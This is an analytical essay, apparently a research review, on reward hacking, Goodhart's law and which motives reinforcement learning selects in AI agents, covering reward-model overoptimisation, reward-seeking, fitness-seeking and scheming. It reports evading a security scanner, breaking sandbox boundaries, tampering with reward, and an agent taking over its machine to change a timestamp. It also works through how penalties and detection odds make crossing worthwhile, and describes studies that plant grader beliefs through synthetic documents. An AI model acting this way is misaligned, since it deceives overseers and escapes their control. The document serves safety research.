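The general idea is known as Goodhart's law, after an economist who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens in language models.

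Developers often train language models against a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring how far the reward model's scores drift from real human preferences would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the large "gold" model.

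They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was RL. In both cases they tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
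- d(α − β log d) for RL,

where α and β are constants that depend on things like the size of the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at α/β, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but a larger language model did not over-optimise more. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. In these experiments, the amount of optimisation mattered more than the size of the model being optimised, so a more capable model does not always exploit its objective more.

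Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall if the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. If the true scores and the noise vary equally, half of each apparent gain is real, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall requires a different kind of noise or another mechanism, such as a proxy that is badly wrong about unusual answers.

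Their experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work found the same pattern in newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and the RL formula fitted there too, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on data. They proved for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

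√min(K, log M),

where K is the divergence the designers allow and M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed the square root of log M closely. Data is an expensive way to raise this ceiling. If the gain were simply proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent.

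In this model, allowing more divergence than log M does not increase the true gain. If the proxy makes ideal use of its data, the true gain levels off rather than falling. This suggests that the decline in Gao and colleagues' curve comes from proxies that are confidently wrong, and not simply from a shortage of information.

All three studies used a model as the judge and optimised written answers rather than the behaviour of agents in an environment. Results for agents are less smooth. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, and describe cases where the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

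### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines incomplete objectives. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to optimise only revenue and engagement.

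Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8, and no attribute can go below zero. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still increase, so the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. The total rises and then falls, as in the reward-model experiments, even though revenue and engagement are measured without noise or error.

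Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes, so the optimisation wouldn't have converged.

Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster, but they also give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a very long way. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely, since each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before.

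The result depends on the assumption that the attributes compete. If sacrificing something wouldn't help the score, the agent has no reason to sacrifice it. For example, an agent fixing a bug gains nothing by deleting the user's photographs unless it needs the disk space. The result therefore predicts damage to things that limit the agent's score, but gives no reason to expect general destructiveness.

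Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the agent leave attributes the objective omits as they are, which is hard when nobody can list them. The other is to keep revising the objective as the world changes. This can work if the agent doesn't waste resources, change things faster than people can respond, or interfere with the revisions.

### When the omitted thing is a boundary

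An objective can omit the requirement that an agent stay inside its sandbox. If the score depends only on whether the agent finishes the task, staying inside does not raise the score, and leaving may improve the agent's chance of success.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The permitted route succeeds with probability 0.1 and a forbidden route succeeds with probability 0.8. If the agent crosses the boundary, it loses c with probability q, the chance that someone or something catches it. Crossing is worth 0.8 − qc on average and staying inside is worth 0.1, so an agent that cares only about the score does better by crossing whenever

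qc < 0.7.

If the task is impossible by permitted means, staying inside is worth nothing and the limit rises to 0.8. Without monitoring, q is zero and crossing is always worth more than staying inside. If monitoring catches one crossing in ten, the penalty needed to deter crossing is more than seven times the value of finishing the task, or more than eight times if the task is impossible by permitted means.

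In general, crossing is the agent's better option when qc is less than the forbidden route's chance of success minus the permitted route's. This is one way a more capable agent can overreach more without any change in its goals. An agent that is bad at escaping sandboxes might succeed by the forbidden route only 5 percent of the time, so it would do better with the permitted route even if nobody punished crossing. If training raises that success rate to 80 percent, the same objective favours crossing. Getting better at the permitted route has the opposite effect, so the result depends on which skill improves faster.

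The calculation also shows why a penalty that works on ordinary tasks could fail on broken ones. If the permitted route succeeds 75 percent of the time, an expected penalty of just over 0.05 is enough to keep the agent on it. If a configuration mistake makes the task impossible by that route, the penalty needed rises to 0.8, sixteen times as much, and the designers may not know that anything has changed.

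Penalties also give the agent a reason to avoid detection. With a penalty c of 10 and a probability q of 0.1 of being caught, the expected penalty is 1 and the agent stays inside. If it can halve q, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 and the agent again does better by crossing. The OpenAI model that split up a credential to get it past a security scanner was lowering q in this sense, whatever its motive.

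Another option is to reward the agent for stopping and honestly reporting that it is stuck. If that report earns 0.3, crossing increases the agent's expected reward only when qc is below 0.5, whether the task is impossible or just hard. However, the agent will also give up on every task where its chance of succeeding by permitted means is below 30 percent, including some that users would want it to keep trying.

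The same numbers can describe training even if the agent does no calculation. If attempts that cross the boundary score higher on average than attempts that don't, RL will tend to strengthen crossing. The OpenAI agent earned its reward this way when it altered a post's timestamp.

The largest omission from the calculation is an agent that values the boundary itself. Suppose the agent assigns a disvalue v to crossing, whether or not anyone notices. It then crosses only if qc + v < 0.7, and if v is more than 0.7 it stays inside even when it isn't monitored or could hide the crossing. An agent might also treat the boundary as a rule and never compare the two routes at all. Developers would like their agents to behave this way, and the calculation doesn't rule it out.

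It also leaves out agents that misunderstand the boundary or misjudge q and c, and it ignores harm to other people. More basically, it assumes that the agent wants the score, but an agent trained on a score may have learned to want something else.

### The same behaviour in many kinds of optimiser

If the theory is right, exploiting a flawed objective shouldn't require a language model, a hacking test or any understanding of graders. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) provides evidence for this by collecting 26 cases from several areas of machine learning, which represent the work of more than 100 researchers. For 16 of the cases, the scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts. The cases include systems that got round human oversight of physical manipulation tasks, and one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to make it look as though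 it had succeeded.

A 2020 collection by Lehman and colleagues covers evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a design and keep the versions that score best. In a well-known case from that field, which Skalse and colleagues also mention, a circuit that was meant to evolve its own oscillator instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The circuit didn't need to want to cheat or know that it had a grader for this to happen, because the search process tried many variations and one scored well for a reason the designers hadn't thought of.

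Dharna and colleagues concentrated on surprises that came up while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model will manipulate or coerce people. The collection is useful here because an experimenter's attempt to provoke bad behaviour can't explain most of the cases.

These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers picked them for being surprising and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Dharna and colleagues write that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" and that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) can make old failures worse. Selected cases can show that such failures still occur in newer models, but not that they have become more frequent or more serious. Overreach also requires that a system knew it was crossing a line. A surprising result can't establish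 this on its own, since the circuit produced one without any such knowledge.

The collection also includes successes. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move in its second game against Lee Sedol that broke the conventions taught to human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard opening patterns that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Because the same search can find loopholes in a bad objective and discoveries in a good one, weakening it to prevent loopholes can also prevent discoveries.

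### Does optimisation need a limit?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means restricting the available policies, controlling the optimisation, or not optimising a reward function at all. Others go further and argue that a limit is necessary.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. Its example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would do little harm because its code wouldn't be accepted.

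They prove that under certain conditions a capable enough agent will do worse than one that knows nothing, unless its objective carries an enormous amount of information about what the designers want, at least D/p. Here p is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million, the designers need to describe something like a million safe outcomes, because any single one will probably be out of the agent's reach.

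The proof depends heavily on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they keep the groups independent of each other and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on up to 1,000 prompts still picked out better answers to 128 new ones, so information about what is good does carry over to some extent. But nobody has shown that it carries over far enough to protect against a much stronger optimiser.

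Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even a little information about the designers' preferences can produce a proxy that improves on the starting point, provided the optimisation is weak enough. They acknowledge that weaker optimisation also gives up some of what the AI could have achieved.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the most general case in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers intended. The effect of strong optimisation then depends on whether extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. If they are, a very high score usually means a very good outcome. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score is mostly error, and further optimisation can make things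 worse without limit. Developers can't know which case they are in or when further optimisation will start to do harm. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, and that without one its developers are likely to lose control of it.

The premises support caution better than they support this conclusion. The results about extreme values hold for particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and not knowing which case applies doesn't show that the bad one does. They call the bad case a "plausible default", which seems fair, but that doesn't make it necessary. The argument for loss of control also relies on instrumental convergence, so it inherits the gaps in that thesis.

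In practice, nobody can know where to set a safe limit on optimisation without finding the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak of their curves only because they had a gold score to check against. They also found that RL uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so divergence can't serve as a common unit for limiting both. They point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. For example, an agent might need very little divergence to run one forbidden command.

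The evidence does support a weaker claim, that developers shouldn't keep optimising a fixed, imperfect objective without some independent check on the results. They could limit optimisation, revise the objective as problems appear, or give the agent reasons other than its score to respect boundaries.

Quantilisation, which Taylor proposed in 2016, is a specific way to weaken optimisation. It starts from a base distribution of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as the plans a human might come up with. A normal optimiser takes the plan with the highest proxy score, while a quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction f of the base distribution, ranked by that score. No plan can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one base plan in 10,000 crosses a boundary and f is 1 percent, the quantiliser picks a plan that crosses it at most one time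 in 100, however high such plans score on the proxy.

The same arithmetic limits good plans. If only one base plan in 10,000 solves a hard problem, a quantiliser with f at 1 percent solves it at most one time in 100. Raising f makes the quantiliser safer but less useful. The guarantee also depends on crossings being rare in the base distribution. If earlier training had rewarded crossings, so that 2 percent of the model's plans included one, the bound at the same f would be 200 percent, which rules out nothing.

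## Theory: which motives training selects

An agent trained on a score might want the score itself, or something that happened to correlate with it in training. It might also just have habits that used to raise its score. These possibilities lead to different behavior in new situations. Researchers disagree about which of them RL tends to produce, and the oldest dispute is over whether a model trained with reward comes to want reward.

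### Does training with reward make a model want reward?

Alex Turner, who led the work on the original power-seeking theorem, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. He starts from what reward does in policy-gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms that developers commonly use on language models. After an attempt, the algorithm changes the model's parameters θ by roughly

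Δθ = η · G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), where G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave the action it took at step t, ∇ log π is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. The return, G_t, is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards, with later ones discounted by γ. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, which sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces whatever computation led to the action. The model does not need to observe the reward or even have a concept of it.

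Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its routines for finding rubbish and reaching bins. Later it may become clever enough to work out what the button does. By then it cares about getting rubbish into bins, which pressing the button doesn't achieve. It can also predict that rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Many people similarly avoid addictive drugs that they know would feel very good, because taking them would change what they want.

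Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want high reward. By the same reasoning, people would try to have as many descendants as possible, because evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "get reward", "reach the goal" and "go to red things" equally.

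In the same year, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their idealised agent has to learn from experience what its goal is. Its designers send it a large reward when they like the state of the world. The agent can conclude that its goal is either that state of the world or the sending of the reward. Its experience fits both hypotheses, because the two have always occurred together. It could test them by triggering the reward signal without otherwise changing the world. If a reward arrives, that supports the second hypothesis, which no observation can refute. The agent then does best by taking control of the signal and stopping anyone from taking it back.

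The argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person, and must act rationally on the value of learning more. It must have no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal is what counts, and must be able to test that hypothesis with little sacrifice. Interfering with the signal must be possible, and the agent must be able to beat the people who try to stop it. Michael Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards much more simply by winning at chess than by a memory cell in a computer. If an agent has a short horizon, a test uses up more of the time it cares about, so the sacrifice is no longer small.

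Turner objects to the list's assumption that the agent is trying to get reward in the first place. Cohen defends the assumption by arguing that some tasks require it. To do well over fifty plays of an unfamiliar video game, for example, an agent must use the early rounds to find out what earns points and the later ones to earn them. That is deliberate pursuit of reward, and an agent that learns to do this in games could do the same elsewhere. Critics answered that people also chase points out of competitiveness or for fun, without caring about the points for their own sake. Cohen replied that if an agent is trying to maximise reward, its deeper reason for doing so makes no difference to what it will do.

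He is right as long as a higher score serves the player's deeper reason for playing. Editing the scoreboard doesn't help a player who wants to be good at the game. The game also displays its score, while a language model in RL usually doesn't see its reward during an attempt, though it may see test results that let it guess. So the game argument makes it plausible that models learn to work out what scores well, but it doesn't show that they would take over the scoring system.

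*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defends the stronger claim. It describes tampering as a "uniquely rational" solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously, because changing one memory location yields more reward than any amount of honest work. Such an agent would expect people to shut it down if they caught it, so it would first have to stay running, hide its intentions and gain enough power to tamper safely. This would give it a motive for self-preservation and deception well before it tampered. The reasoning is sound for an agent that wants reward indefinitely and is willing to wait for it. Turner denies that training produces agents that want reward in this way. A model could also want reward only for its current task, which would give it no reason to wait.

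In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training can't reinforce thoughts about it. By 2025 he had changed his mind about this part of his argument, because a language model has read about reward before RL begins. It may already think "this will score well", and RL can strengthen that thought. Models may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously. To meet his strict test, a model that hasn't been told to maximise reward would have to choose reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, and would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He cites as support an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude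 towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

He also thinks that nearly all the reward hacking observed in language models is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into the code, which doesn't require any interest in the reward signal. His standard is much narrower than Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoint was reward-seeking by their definition when it gave an even number to suit a grader, although it didn't tamper with the reward signal. Much of the apparent conflict between "models seek reward" and "reward is not the target" comes from this difference.

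### Several motives, one training record

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general way to think about the question, called the behavioural selection model. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", meaning anything inside the AI that drives its choices, such as a goal or a habit. During training, a pattern causes actions, and when those actions earn reward, the algorithm reinforces the pattern. A pattern that gains influence this way keeps it when developers deploy the AI. Predicting an AI's motives therefore means looking for patterns that lead to their own reinforcement during training.

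Three kinds of pattern do well by this measure. Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers pursue the same things because influence in deployment would help them gain power for some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges are bundles of narrower motives, such as "make the tests pass" and "agree with the user", that together happen to score well. In the idealised case, all three produce the same behaviour in training: whatever training most strongly favours, including cheating where it is rewarded.

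Training can only choose between motives in episodes where they lead to different actions. The rest depends on how much influence each motive had at the start. A toy calculation illustrates this, although real models don't keep a separate tally for each motive. Suppose a habit starts with ten times as much influence as a reward-seeking motive, and each reward multiplies the influence of every motive that led to the rewarded action by 1.1. While both motives lead to the same actions, the ratio stays at ten to one however long training goes on. Now suppose that in one episode out of a hundred, the grader rewards something that a reward-seeker would do and the habit would not. After 1,000 episodes, the habit's lead has shrunk to about four to one. After 3,000, the reward-seeking motive is ahead by about 1.7 to one.

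When the agent that took over its machine to change a post's timestamp was rewarded, the reward strengthened any motive that would have led it to do this, including a habit of getting past obstacles, a wish to score well and a long-range plan to look useful. The reward also selected against motives that would have made the agent stop at the boundary. Episodes like this can therefore make overreach more common while leaving it unclear which motive is responsible.

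Why a model games tests affects how it will behave in new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent reward-seeker would find new ways to get reward as they became available. A kludge that games tests because doing so worked in training is unlikely to carry out a strategy unlike anything it met there. Similarly, evolution favoured curiosity, status-seeking and appetite for risk in some of our ancestors, and today people with these different motives lead quite different lives.

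The follow-up acknowledges that the model ignores the particular route by which a motive develops. The model also ignores an AI's reflection on its own motives, which the follow-up says "might be the dominant cause" of the motives it ends up with. Much human motivation comes from culture rather than selection in the distant past, and AIs that share memories and messages might change in a similar way after training. The model is therefore more useful for predicting which motives survive RL than for predicting how they develop once an agent has been running for a long time.

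### Wanting reward for itself or as a means

A fitness-seeker and a schemer may both write "this should score well" in their chain of thought and act on it. But the fitness-seeker, which wants reward for its own sake, should take a large reward now even if doing so reveals its motive and leads the developers to replace it. The schemer, which wants reward as a means to later influence, should turn the offer down if accepting would mean losing that influence.

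A model that isn't a reward-seeker could write the same sentence. Turner points out that "reward" may be shorthand for doing well, or a term the model picked up from reading about AI. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned to assume that users want whatever scores well. It would behave much like a reward-seeker until someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

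### Fitness-seeking and its variants

Redwood Research argues that people who worry about reward-seekers should worry about fitness-seekers in general, because the reasons to expect reward-seekers also apply to other fitness-seekers. The three main variants of fitness-seeker differ in the model's goal.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, and it need not be a single conversation. If developers score a model's work and then separately score its review of that work, the work and the review are two episodes. During the review, a reward-on-the-episode seeker doesn't care about the reward for the work, so it has a reason to report its own earlier cheating if developers reward honesty in the review.

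A return-on-the-action seeker aims for a high return G_t on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, and this agent behaves the same as one that seeks reward on the episode. The two differ when developers adjust the reinforcement of each step separately, for example by adding a score for how sensible the step looked. Redwood Research thinks a return-on-the-action seeker might be safer, since no single action is enough to take over. It puts little weight on this argument because the agent could still learn to cooperate across actions.

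A deployment influence-seeker is a cognitive pattern that seeks to control the model's behavior in deployment and will give up reward to do so. This variant is the hardest to detect because it behaves well in tests where misbehaving would lead developers to drop the model.

Redwood Research thinks fitness-seeking is more likely than scheming because a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning. Both kinds of agent have a single goal that applies in every situation, and training may favour such a goal because it gets reinforced everywhere. But a schemer must also follow the rule that it should seek reward because this serves its long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't. The second half of that rule is never used in training, so it may disappear and leave an agent that simply seeks reward.

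This is a reasonable argument against schemers, but it gives much less reason to expect fitness-seekers over kludges. Turner in effect expects something like kludges, and he could accept everything Redwood Research says about the schemer's extra reasoning. As Redwood Research notes, the argument also doesn't favour influence-seekers over schemers, since influence-seekers too want something beyond training performance. Redwood Research also says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise at all. Developers can make them less likely through inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring. A model that means to follow instructions can then score as well as one that cheats, so training is less likely to replace it.

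### Why it might be safer at first and dangerous later

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts fitness-seekers with the classic schemer, which seeks control of the world's resources and shares that aim with all its copies. Many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy, because developers can give them a high reward using almost no resources. They are also selfish. If developers use one copy of a model to monitor another, a monitor that seeks only its own reward has no reason to cover for the other copy and some reason to report it.

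Reward-seekers should also be easy to notice. A reward-seeker can't wait years for its chance, because it wants the reward for the current episode, and it may try something blatant to rescue a failing attempt. Redwood Research also proposes "honest tests", in which developers give a model real control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container, tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so if it believes the offer, but an AI may reasonably suspect that the developers will step in and train against whatever it does.

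If developers find a reward-seeker this way and train it until it passes, they may have removed the motive, or they may have taught the model to distrust honest tests. They may also have selected for an influence-seeker, which passes in order to stay in use. Developers in a race might accept the passing model without finding out which of these happened. Redwood Research expects repeated rounds of this to push models towards motives that are harder to find and remove.

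Its other concerns apply even if a model hides nothing. A fitness-seeker does good work only where someone can check it, and safety research is harder to check than work on making models more capable. Developers could end up with a large body of AI-written safety research that looks good but has serious flaws, which Redwood Research calls Potemkin work. An agent that is easy to satisfy is also vulnerable to outside offers. If it would cooperate with its developers for a promise of reward, it might help another person or AI for the same promise.

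The motive might also change during use. If an agent that wants reward finds strong evidence that nobody is scoring it, it isn't clear what it should want, and it might settle on something more ambitious. This only has to happen once if the agent can pass the new goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. An agent with a long-term goal has more reason to spread it than one that only wants a good score today. A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might also decide that seizing control of its reward is more reliable than trusting people to keep providing it.

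Redwood Research describes all this as speculative. The last step is the weakest, because an agent whose wants are so easy to satisfy has little to gain from a takeover that might fail. In Carlsmith's condition for seeking power, the gain G is small and the honest alternative N is good. The step becomes plausible only if the chance of success is very high or the agent doubts that people will keep giving it what it wants. To produce poor work that looks good, an agent only has to respond to what someone can measure.

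### Short episodes and long goals

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Rohin Shah gave a related reason to doubt the more dramatic outcomes. Shah heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself. He agrees that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But he says they won't run RL over attempts that last a year. They might run it over "a week or a month at most", so by default he expects a model that takes whatever chances it finds to get a high score by the end of that time. He argues that taking over the world makes sense only as a step towards a much longer-range goal.

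Shah doesn't rule out the longer-range goals. A model that learns to deceive on short tasks might carry this over to long ones, and he knows of no argument against that possibility, but he says nobody has shown it to be the likely result. He is also unconvinced by most current examples of models that appear to scheme. In some, the model seems to him to be playing the part of an evil AI from science fiction, and in others it is arguably protecting a good value. The good behavior of current models doesn't reassure him much either, because they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him.

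One reply is that episodes are getting longer. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, put the limit at a week "for now" in his written summary. The following month, OpenAI wrote that its long-running models may act over hours, days or even weeks. It was describing models in use, so the statement doesn't settle whether training attempts now last longer than a week too, as some readers wondered. Attempts lasting weeks would still fall within the month that Shah allowed for. But developers who want agents to do well on month-long projects have an obvious reason to train them on long projects, and the longer the episode, the more time an agent has to benefit from resources it gathers.

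How far ahead a reward-seeker plans depends on how long it thinks its episode is. As Redwood Research points out, a reward-seeker that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has far more room for ambitious plans than one that expects a score after building a single piece of software. It could come to see its deployment this way even if no training attempt lasted more than a few days, for example because developers score the combined work of many runs. Splitting a large project into small, separately scored tasks would shorten the horizon again, but the pieces would fit together less well.

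Shah's argument about takeover as the default is convincing, but it is no reason to worry less about overreach on the scale of the 2026 incidents. Even an agent that wants a good score within a few days has a reason to break out of its sandbox if doing so would improve that score.

### What each explanation predicts

An agent may go too far because it misunderstood, had a trained habit of finishing tasks, was trying to satisfy the grader, or was pursuing a longer-run goal. These theories let us predict how the four cases should differ. To test these predictions, useful experiments change one condition and hold the rest constant.

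The most direct test for reward-seeking is to tell the model that the grader now rewards something else. A reward-seeker that believes this should change its behaviour at once, because it acts on its beliefs about what scores well, while a habit should change only with new training. A model with a longer-run goal is harder to tell from a reward-seeker, since it also does what the grader rewards whenever a good score helps it. The two should behave differently when scoring well would make the model lose later influence.

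Removing the grader is only a partial test of whether an agent overreaches to get reward. Redwood Research distinguishes reward-seekers that always act as if they might be in training from those that care less about reward when they think nobody is scoring them. Without a grader, the first kind would behave the same, while the second would fall back on its other motives, good or bad. Overreach that continues without a grader therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking, though a sharp drop would be evidence that the overreach isn't simply a habit.

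Clarifying the instructions mainly tests whether the agent misunderstood them, but it can also affect a reward-seeker that takes the new wording as a sign of what the grader will check. An impossible task puts the most pressure on both habit and reward-seeking, because the agent can't succeed without cheating, lying or going out of bounds. A longer-run goal gives an agent no special reason to do these things on one impossible task, unless failure would put its position at risk or the attempt would gain it lasting access.

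The predictions below assume that one motive dominates and that the model detects the change. Real agents probably have mixed motives, so a result would usually make some explanations more likely without ruling out all the others.

| Explanation | The grader's preference changes | No grader is present | The instruction is made clearer | The task is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Little change, unless the news clears up what the user wants | Little change | Overreach drops sharply | Stops once it understands that the limit is deliberate; may first treat it as a fault |
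| Habit of finishing tasks | Little change until new training | Continues where the setting resembles training | Drops somewhat, less if training often paid off despite such instructions | Keeps trying routes, including forbidden ones |
| Reward-seeking | Switches to the new preference, even against the user's wishes | Either acts as if a grader might exist or falls back on other motives | Little change, unless it expects the grader to check compliance | Fakes or forces a result if that would score; reports failure if honesty scores better |
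| Longer-run goal | Follows the grader while this helps the goal | Pursues the goal more openly if it feels safe from detection | Complies where people can see, less so elsewhere | Usually stops, unless failure threatens its position or the attempt brings lasting access |

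## Experiments that test whether models follow the grader

A reward-seeking model should change its behaviour as soon as it believes that the grader rewards something else, whereas a model acting out of habit should continue until new training changes it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues tested this prediction by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards and comparing their behaviour.

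The setup had to be this elaborate because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers can tell them apart only when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

The simplest way to create a conflict between the user and the grader is to describe it in the prompt, as in the test where the user wanted an odd number and the grader an even one. But a model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice, so it was seeking reward while appearing to follow the user. GPT-5.5 also took such a conflict for a test, and wrote its code the user's way. A model might also not believe the prompt, since the claims in the experiment were false and often implausible, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing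 a loop.

### Planting a belief

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented documents to change what it treats as true. For each claim, they wrote a description of a fictional world where the claim was true. A language model broke this description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers, totaling roughly 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). None of these documents are in the prompt when the trained model writes code, so it has to recall the claim as it would anything else it learned in training.

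One of the documents, a screencast script, claimed that solutions in a certain style passed 96 percent of a grader's quality checks. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI responded, because a model could have imitated that response regardless of what anyone wanted.

Most of the planted preferences concerned Python coding style, such as whether to build a list in a single expression (a comprehension) or step by step in a loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to catch an error and carry on or stop at once. These choices have no right answer and come up in many kinds of program, so they show whose preference a model follows without also testing its skill.

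The documents assigned these preferences to four parties: the grader that scores code during RL, the worldwide community of people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership (standing in for the developer), and EU law, in the form of a fictional Digital Code Clarity Act. EU law served as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while coding.

### Belief transfer and the contrastive design

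In early experiments, each copy of a model learned from documents about only one party. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions, and the other learned that the grader prefers loops. Højmark and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to please a known party. It didn't work, because behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described.

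The models' reasoning showed why. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, and it had learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it used comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It may partly be a side effect of the training method, if teaching a model one party's preference also changes its beliefs about another's. It can also be a sensible inference. If the grader rewards comprehensions, a helpful model might infer that users like them too, and switching to comprehensions for that reason isn't evidence of reward-seeking.

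To solve this, the researchers taught each copy of the model that the grader and users have conflicting preferences. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learned the reverse. A model can then no longer use comprehensions on the assumption that users share the grader's preference. The researchers also matched the amount of text about each party and kept the documents similar in tone and variety.

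Let R₁ be how often the model uses comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't, and R₂ how often it uses them when users want them and the grader doesn't. The log-odds gap is

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

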